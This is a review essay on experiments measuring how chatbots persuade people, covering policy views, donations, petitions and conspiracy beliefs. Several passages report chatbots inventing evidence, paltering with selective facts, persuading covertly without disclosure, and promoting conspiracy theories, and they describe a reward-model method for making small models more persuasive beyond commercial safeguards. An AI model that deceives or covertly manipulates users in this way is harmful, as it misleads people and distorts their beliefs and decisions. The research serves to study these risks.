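The 2026 studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, supported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are the most demanding test of human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees in four experiments. In the first three, a chatbot or a person argued for one of ten British policy positions. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, all instructed to provide information.

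The human persuaders fell into five groups. In the table, the effect is the shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat, and the last column shows how much larger the AI's effect was.

| Human persuaders | Pay and bonuses | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | Three hours of practice in a tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
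| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £8.50 per conversation | Eight hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about £10 per conversation | 16 hours of paid research and seven of practice in total | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

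The selected laypeople were the most successful of 1,154 online workers in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, choosing those they thought they could argue best. Selected laypeople and debaters could earn £15 per conversation by matching the AI, and proportionally less if they fell short. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

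Averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two studies. The highest human estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI. The estimation method pulls extreme results towards the group average, which makes outstanding persuaders harder to spot. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, but about 16 would be expected by chance if everyone had only equalled the AI. The study therefore found no convincing example of a person who outperformed the AI.

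The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position. Of these people, 48% supported the position after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

For the second study, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They used a tool to practise against the AI, read its instructions and review their own past conversations, including how far each had persuaded the other person. The tool could also show what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

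The debaters learned to write more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer, and the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation (statements that could be verified as true or false) rose by 54%. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. In an analysis of the first two studies together, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 afterwards. (The 4.6 points in the table come from the first study alone.)

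Making the AI match the debaters' typical length and speed had a much clearer effect. In the second study, the restricted chatbots described earlier had no lead over the coached debaters; the estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. They did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted chatbots, even though their conversations had almost as many turns.

The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues think the amount of information the AI can deliver explains the result. Unrestricted chatbots made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Under the restriction, participants' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt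 understood fell by about half as much.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and people was no longer significant. Liu and colleagues had instead linked Claude's success in the quiz to words that express total certainty, such as "completely". In the 2026 studies, however, the AI used fewer of these words than people did.

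However, the number of claims is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which implies that the coached debaters made between four and five. The restricted chatbots made more than twice as many but were no more persuasive. The researchers also did not randomly assign the number of claims, so persuaders who made more claims may have been better in other ways too.

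### Asking for real donations

The fourth study measured donations from a £1 bonus. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers, talked to Claude Opus 4.6, or discussed a neutral subject with a chatbot. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what donations achieve in practice.

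Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with the neutral conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. The study describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference of 14.7p is more precise, with a confidence interval from 11.3p to 18.1p. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude, and donors also gave about 13p more on average.

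Participants rated Claude higher than the canvassers on all seven fundraising techniques the researchers asked about, and as more empathetic. Such uniform ratings are weak evidence of why Claude succeeded, because people who had just decided to give may have looked back favourably on everything about the conversation.

### What was left months later

The follow-up in September 2026 found that the AI's advantage had become much smaller. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4).

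The AI's effects did not fade faster than those of the human persuaders. The AI kept about 14% of its original effect and the humans about 5%, although both shares are imprecise. Hackenburg and colleagues had considered that the AI's effects might fade faster, because a rapid stream of long messages gives people less chance to think of objections.

About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, participants received another £1 and could again give some of it away. By then, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on donations, so someone who gives after a conversation has not necessarily become a more generous supporter of the charity.

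### How fair was the contest?

Human persuaders in the experiments could not paste text or type ahead, whereas a campaigner at a desk could send prepared paragraphs within seconds. Since the AI's lead depended on writing long messages quickly, these rules may have made the lead larger than it would be in an ordinary messaging app.

The experts were also working in an unfamiliar medium, text chat. Competitive debaters normally speak to judges, and canvassers can usually hear hesitation in a person's voice or see their expression. The coached debaters had about seven hours of live practice in the chat, so inexperience is a less likely explanation for their results. The canvassers had no practice conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. But neither they nor the earlier researchers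 compared a chatbot with a skilled canvasser on a doorstep.

All the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to convince. A doctor or close friend may need only a few words because they can rely on trust built over years. The results apply to the many campaigners and fundraisers who write to people they have never met. The results don't show that a chatbot would persuade people better than someone they already know.

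Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so the AI might lose its lead if it had to identify itself. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), political messages written by AI were about as persuasive with an AI label as with a label that named a human author. But that experiment used single messages, and people might react differently to a label on a 14-minute conversation.

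Finally, participants were paid for their attention. This helped both the human persuaders and the chatbots, so it distorts estimates of each one's effect more than the comparison between them. A typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a campaign that much time. The field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that everyday influence may be far weaker.

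## What makes a chatbot persuasive, and does accuracy matter?

In the 2025 British experiments, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested which features of a chatbot make it persuasive. They randomly varied the language model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. The 76,977 participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 models, all from May 2025 or earlier. Today's models may have larger or smaller effects, but the results show how much each factor mattered compared with the others.

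| Factor | Comparison | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model scale | Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 | 15% |
| Training for persuasion, small open model | A second model picks the replies | 3.0 (from 5.9 to 9.0) | 51% |
| Training for persuasion, commercial models | A second model picks the replies | 0.6 | 6% |
| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 (from 8.3 to 10.6) | 27% |
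| Personalisation | The chatbot has information about the participant in advance | 0.4 | 5% |

The 51% and the 27% are the headline figures in the paper's abstract. The 51% comes from one small model that started well behind the commercial ones, so it is weak evidence of how much more persuasive a leading chatbot could become.

### Larger models

Researchers often measure a model's scale by the number of arithmetic operations that went into its initial training. Commercial models are hard to compare on this basis because they also differ in their post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took ten open models and trained them all on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, the persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of C, the training computation in units of 10²¹ operations:

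effect ≈ 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀ C

The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, has a C of about 36,450. The equation predicts an effect of 8.8 points, and the measured effect was 8.7. For the smallest, a Qwen model with a C of 7.2, the equation predicts 2.0 points, and the measured effect was 1.2. Because the equation is logarithmic, each additional 1.83 points requires ten times as much computation.

Among the commercial models, larger models were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5, which is probably a much larger model, moved it by 10.5. In a direct comparison, the March version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a bigger difference than the 3.2 points the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computation.

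Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training matters more than scale for leading models. They had to infer this, because OpenAI doesn't disclose what it changed between the two versions. The sizes of commercial models are also rough estimates. The main text gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4o's training, while a supplementary table gives a figure four times as high.

### Training a chatbot to persuade

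The researchers tried two ways of making a model more persuasive. The first was to train it to imitate conversations that seemed especially persuasive. They predicted each participant's final opinion from the issue, the first rating and personal characteristics, then picked out the conversations in which opinion had moved furthest beyond the prediction. They trained the open models on about 9,000 of these. The gain was only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. An unusually large shift may have depended more on the participant than on the chatbot's technique, which would have left little to imitate.

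The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment and cut each one off after every turn, which gave them several unfinished versions of each conversation.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from an unfinished conversation how persuasive it would turn out to be. The copy also had to predict the participant's next message and later ratings of the conversation, which helped to stop it from merely memorising examples.
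3. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies to each message from the participant.
4. The reward model scored every draft, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

In symbols, if h is the conversation so far and r₁ to r₁₂ are the drafts, the participant receives

r* = the draft rᵢ with the highest R(h, rᵢ)

where R is the reward model's prediction. This step leaves the chatbot that writes the drafts unchanged. The method resembles the 2022 charity agent that simulated continuations of three candidate replies, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested theirs on people whom they had randomly assigned to chatbots with and without it.

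Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points across the two open Llama models. The smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 9.0 points, slightly ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain for commercial models was only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that a commercial model's drafts are more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with few resources could use the method to make a small, freely available model highly persuasive and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But their own system wasn't so easy to reproduce, because its reward model was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

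### Instructions and the number of facts

The researchers also gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. The table compares their effects with that of the basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The last column counts the fact-checkable claims in GPT-4o's conversations in the first experiment.

| Instructions | Difference from the basic prompt | Claims per conversation |
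|---|---|---|
| Information: present new facts and evidence | +2.3 points | 8.0 |
| Mixture: choose freely among the strategies | +1.4 | 3.4 |
| Debate: combine many arguments and rebut objections | +1.3 | 3.9 |
| Norms: show that other people agree | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Storytelling: describe people's experiences | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Basic prompt | – | 1.6 |
| Moral reframing: appeal to the participant's values | −0.8 | 1.0 |
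| Deep canvassing: listen at length, then argue | −1.5 | 0.9 |

The similar order of the two columns is the main evidence for the information account, the idea that chatbots persuade by supplying many facts that seem relevant. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all the chatbot versions they tested, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness, and 75% among commercial models.

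But the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or better organised. The norms prompt doubled the number of claims without making GPT-4o reliably more persuasive. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation in the Llama models. At 0.3 points each, those claims would explain only about a third of a point of its 2.3-point gain.

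The psychological strategies may also have failed more because chatbots used them than because the strategies themselves are weak. The storytelling prompt told the model to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, so it had to make that person up. Deep canvassing begins with listening, and these conversations averaged only seven turns. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such methods might work better for human persuaders, whom people may find more empathetic.

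*Just the Facts* (2026) tests this more directly, using chatbots that tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Chatbots that could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced belief by about 7 points less than the standard version. Chatbots that had to be brief did about as well as the standard version, with 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and about a third fewer claims. Facts therefore seem to matter a great deal, but adding more may help little past some point.

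Evidence from the other political experiments is mixed. Chatbots were no longer more persuasive than expert debaters when limited to human writing speed and length, which fits the information account. But Chen and colleagues found that the information prompt made some models more persuasive and others less so.

### Tailoring the argument

People feared that political campaigns could use personal data to influence voters long before chatbots existed, and this fear became widespread after claims about the company Cambridge Analytica's role in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election. Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways of tailoring chatbots' messages to each participant. In the first experiment, half of the chatbots received the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. Later experiments added details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. The researchers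 also trained some models on personalised conversations and gave the personal data to the reward model. These methods increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and none added more than one point.

These results are about information the chatbot has before the conversation. A chatbot without that information can still respond to what the participant writes, including objections, so the comparison doesn't measure the total value of adapting to an individual.

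The GPT-4 debates mentioned earlier seem to support tailoring more strongly, because the model did well against people when it had demographic information about them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) first described the debates in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, and the published version had 900 American participants, according to FBK Magazine. However, GPT-4's success combines any advantage it had over people with any gain from the information. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal data.

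In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that messages a language model had customised for the recipient were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Neither were interactive exchanges designed to make people think an issue through. The British experiments, which had far more participants, had similar results for customisation, but their conversations were clearly more persuasive than static messages.

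Tailoring may matter more for personal decisions than for politics. In the study of financial advice described earlier, tailored arguments changed far more people's rankings of shares than untailored ones did. A person's income and plans affect which investment suits them, whereas the case for a new railway line is much the same for everyone.

### Lowering one's guard with a machine

Another possibility is that people counterargue, or mentally argue back, less when they think they are dealing with a machine. Someone who counterargues less will accept more of a message, even if the message is no better. One possible explanation, based on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, is that people who see no persuasive motive have less reason to look for weaknesses.

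Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes evidence for part of this explanation, found by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. People were more open to opposing views on policy when an AI presented them. They saw the AI as better informed and less biased than a person, and less intent on persuading them. This openness could reduce counterarguing, though it isn't a direct measure of how many objections people think of.

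People may well argue back less against a machine, but this lowered guard does not seem to be the main reason chatbots persuade. There is little sign that chatbots lose much of their influence when people mistake them for humans or know that they are trying to persuade. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which chatbots reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised them as AI. In *Just the Facts*, one group learned beforehand that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than with the standard version. The chatbots that beat debaters and canvassers in 2026 also did not disclose that they were AI.

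### Why the more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues found that, overall, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate. They had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100, and counted scores above 50 as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The most persuasive settings generally did worse. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figure fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Changes to the models show a similar pattern, with one exception:

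| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 pp |
| A reward model chooses the Llama models' replies | +2.3 points | −2.2 pp |
| The Llama models imitate persuasive conversations | No reliable change | +4.9 pp |

Falsehoods might cause the extra persuasion, or they might be a side effect of making so many factual claims. A side effect is plausible because the information prompt had the model cite specific studies and concentrate on "NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of". A model that has to keep producing obscure details is more likely to get some of them wrong.

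To test whether lying helped, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B that it could make up evidence. This didn't make it more persuasive and may have made it slightly less so. Among chatbots that made the same number of claims, those that made more false ones were also no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards the side-effect explanation. But permission to lie raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this experiment could hardly have shown how persuasive a much more dishonest chatbot would be.

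Accuracy fell most when several persuasive factors were combined. The researchers used machine learning to identify the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt and other settings was predicted to be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one overall.

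### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories give a clearer test than politics of whether truth has an advantage, because most conspiracy theories are false, while each political side can usually cite some true facts. This research began with the 2024 DebunkBot study, in which participants described why they believed a conspiracy theory and the chatbot answered those particular reasons (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2025). Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months, according to *Reason*.

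That result was encouraging because many people had assumed that conspiracy believers ignore evidence. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, welcomes the idea that facts and evidence can change minds. But the DebunkBot study tested only a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories, so it couldn't show whether one that argued for them would be as persuasive.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, the instructions allowed both kinds of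 chatbot to invent evidence. Participants sent up to ten messages and then rated their belief again.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth compared newer models. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of false claims in the arguments for the theory.

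| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

There was no control conversation because earlier studies had found that belief in conspiracy theories hardly changes after an unrelated chat. The difference between arguing for and against a conspiracy theory doesn't depend on that assumption. With GPT-4o in the first experiment, belief ended up roughly 26 points apart depending on which side the chatbot took. The newer models had larger effects, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation as GPT-4o, so better arguments are not the only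 possible explanation.

On average, the truth had no consistent advantage when the chatbots were free to lie. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. But in the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for a theory often made it seem somewhat more plausible, while arguing against it more often led people to abandon it.

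When the researchers told GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims in these conversations were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points. A powerful model can therefore resist such instructions, but Claude, Gemini and Grok mostly complied.

### What happened when the chatbot had to be accurate

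Instructing GPT-4o to be truthful cut the effect of promoting a theory by about two-thirds but barely changed the effect of arguing against it. One reason is that GPT-4o did not promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was meant to. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

Even when GPT-4o followed its instructions, promoting the theory had only 64% of its previous effect. Costello and colleagues hadn't preregistered this experiment separately, and its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second experiment. But the arguments against conspiracy theories worked about as well as before, so the new participants probably weren't just harder to persuade.

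The instruction did not remove the effect entirely, and false claims can explain only part of what was left. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each of the first three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points when the chatbot argued for the theory. The chatbot could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context, which the researchers call paltering. For example, it could truthfully list several past government secrets and leave the user to infer that a new allegation is also true, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find no errors.

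### Corrections and sharing

After the final rating, the researchers told participants who had heard the case for a theory that the chatbot might have made up information. A new copy of GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted each false claim. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after the first conversation, then fell to 10% after the correction.

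Corrections also more than reversed the average effect. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction came immediately, covered each false claim and followed an admission that the chatbot might have misled the participant. The result shows that such beliefs can be corrected, but they may not usually be, because people who encounter a dishonest chatbot at home will seldom get a correction with all three features.

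In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to post it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, the share willing to post in favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

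In conversations where the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory therefore influenced the posts about three times as much as arguing for it. Across all conversations the ratio was 28, but GPT-5.2's refusals inflate it. Costello and colleagues think people are more cautious about what they say in public because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. This would also explain why arguments against a theory reduced sharing even among people whose private belief had not changed. For ethical reasons, nobody published a post.

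### Can people notice when a chatbot is wrong?

Stafford expects that if people try to fill language models with invented facts, users will trust the models less. That loss of trust could limit the damage, but only if users find out that the facts are false.

Participants in the conspiracy experiments showed little sign of noticing false claims, although the consent form had warned them that the information might be inaccurate. In the first experiment, they rated the chatbot that promoted a theory higher than the one that argued against it, both for new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and for the strength of its arguments (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to the chatbot that promoted the theory. The second experiment gave similar results. However, in the same paper's analysis of all four experiments, the chatbot that argued against the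 theory received slightly higher ratings, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two findings. Either way, the chatbots persuaded people despite making false claims.

Costello and colleagues argue that people can't check facts in the middle of a conversation, so they respond to anything that looks like evidence. This can be consistent with the view that evidence changes minds, because people may weigh the evidence sensibly and still reach a false conclusion if a chatbot made some of it up.

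People can sometimes tell when a chatbot is misleading them. In the quiz with money at stake, participants who recognized one of Claude's arguments as false followed its later advice less often, much as Stafford would expect. But these participants were confident that they knew the right answer, while the conspiracy experiments deliberately recruited people who were unsure.

Asking the chatbot to justify itself is not a reliable check either, because it may respond with the "persuasion bombing" mentioned earlier. MIT Sloan describes this response in a study of 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. Talking to an honest chatbot doesn't necessarily prepare people for a dishonest one. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found that such conversations corrected false beliefs but did not lastingly improve people's ability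 to tell true claims from false ones.

Some people are easier to persuade than others. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) emphasises trust in AI and emotional appeals. Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, so they were easier both to inform and to mislead. Frequent users of AI moved less. They may have learned to be careful, or they may have differed from other people before they used a chatbot.

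## Do the effects reach people's actions and everyday chatbot use?

Most experiments so far measured people's opinions at the end of a conversation that the researchers had arranged. These results may not carry over to daily life, because people may change their minds without acting differently, and they may never have a persuasive conversation with a chatbot. Experiments from 2026 suggest that chatbots can prompt small, immediate actions, but that persuasive conversations seldom arise when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

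### Signing petitions and giving money

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions from organisations such as Save the Children and the Woodland Trust. The 14,779 participants were UK adults. In each of two experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eight petitions and to either a persuasive chatbot or a control conversation on a neutral subject such as recycling. They instructed the persuasive chatbot to get the participant's signature without revealing that aim. Conversations lasted about seven minutes on average.

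The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate web page, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive emails from the organisation. The persuasive chatbots raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports that the raw share rose from roughly 21% to 40%, which matches the second experiment. The two experiments used different instructions and partly different models and petitions, so the larger figure doesn't show that chatbots became more persuasive in six months.

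The conversations also affected what people did with money, although the chatbots' main task was to get signatures:

| Action | Experiment | Effect compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Giving part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 to the petition's organisation | First | 8p more |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money for it | First | 2.3 more clicks |
| Leaving the money raised with it instead of switching to another charity | First | +11.3 pp |
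| Directing 25p to it instead of elsewhere | Second | +6.1 pp |

The result for clicking was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded. The effect on donations was much larger in the fundraising study described earlier, in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude with professional canvassers.

### Changing minds and prompting action

In the second experiment, the effect was larger on signing the petition than on support for it, even though signing takes more effort. Support rose by 0.15 standard deviations (SD), while signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, or about 0.48 SD. The signing figure is converted using an SD of √(0.21 × 0.79) ≈ 0.41, assuming 21% of people sign without persuasion.

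One reason may be that many people already agreed with the petition but had not signed it. In exploratory analyses, the chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among those who did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second mobilisation. A study that measures only opinions can miss mobilisation, because supporters may sign without changing their rating.

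Chatbots that changed opinions more did not reliably win more signatures. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instructions), the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed reliably from zero.

These correlations compare versions of a chatbot rather than individual people, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign. The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on so few versions. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and from about −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong link remains possible.

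The results for factual information provide better evidence that different things drive opinions and actions. In the first experiment, instructions to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasion prompts. But the effects on signing were almost the same, at about 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the information strategy was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at winning signatures:

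| Strategy | Effect on signing |
|---|---|
| Combine any of the other seven strategies | +23.7 pp |
| Help the person plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Build up from shared values to a firm pledge | +20.6 pp |
| Give facts and evidence about the issue | +16.2 pp |

The other four strategies, which included appealing to emotion and getting people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing, fell between the last two rows. The chatbot versions that people said taught them more also changed opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but did not win more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16). The earlier finding that chatbots persuade best when they supply many facts may therefore apply to opinions but not to actions.

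All eight strategies worked, and the differences between them were modest. Much of the effect may have come from what they had in common, such as several minutes of attention to the petition and encouragement to sign it. The experiments can't confirm this, because no group discussed the petition with a neutral chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that signing a petition takes little effort and that the donations were only a few pence. A seven-minute chat might not persuade the same people to get vaccinated or change their diet.

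### An agent's personality

A designer can also change an agent's personality without changing the cause it promotes. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 360 people to one of eight charity agents. Each agent was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, with one agent for each combination. The researchers had predicted that the optimistic, authoritative and emotional versions would raise more.

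The combined personality had no detectable effect on donation decisions. That doesn't rule out a moderate effect, because each agent had only about 45 participants. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 21 percentage points.

The agent's personality did affect how people felt. Participants who talked to pessimistic agents were in a worse mood, felt less affinity with the cause and rated the agent as less trustworthy and less competent. Yet they tended to donate more. This is puzzling because people who trusted the agent more were also more likely to give. A pessimistic appeal might reduce trust but still raise donations, for instance by making people feel bad enough to want to help. Genç and colleagues worry that designers could exploit this, but the study doesn't establish that low mood caused the donations.

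### Tailored advice and sustainable choices

In the financial advice study described earlier, Rahman and colleagues separated two kinds of personalisation: adapting the chatbot's manner to the participant's personality, and adapting its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values. They assigned 60 people to each of the four combinations and kept the evidence and the recommended ranking of three shares the same in all four.

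Only the tailored arguments reliably changed people's rankings, roughly doubling the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the chatbot's manner to the participant made no reliable difference, similar to the null result for personality and donations. People whose first ranking was further from the chatbot's moved more towards it but judged its advice less correct.

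The researchers chose shares that were about equally good long-term investments, so a participant who followed the chatbot did not necessarily make a mistake. For the same reason, the result may not apply when one option is clearly better. Participants only ranked the shares, which is closer to stating an opinion than to investing.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's study, described in the first section, followed people for longer and used a mock shopping task to measure sustainable choices. Straight after the conversations, the four speaking avatars beat the text chatbot by almost exactly as much as they beat no conversation (0.398 to 0.604 against 0.401 to 0.609 in the study's regressions), which implies that the typed conversation had almost no effect. The text chatbot's closest match was an avatar of an ordinary woman, which had similar instructions and the same facts. The avatar's advantage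 must have come from the face, the voice or the spoken conversation, but the study's design doesn't separate these explanations.

About two months later, 287 of the 576 participants returned and repeated the shopping task. Only the group that had talked to a beluga whale avatar still chose sustainable products more often than the group without a conversation. This result should be read cautiously, because half of the original participants were missing and the beluga did not do significantly better than the other avatars. The design also included another conversation in between, so the later result can't be attributed to the first conversation alone. A technical fault left usable records of that middle session for only 142 people.

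### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the topic and made sure that participants discussed it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it occasionally tries to change their minds. There was a real precedent in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Grok's claims were easy to notice, but a company could instruct its chatbot to be subtler.

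The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice conversations and a choice between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. Participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. They spent at least four weeks getting used to the service and were paid for tasks such as planning trips. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

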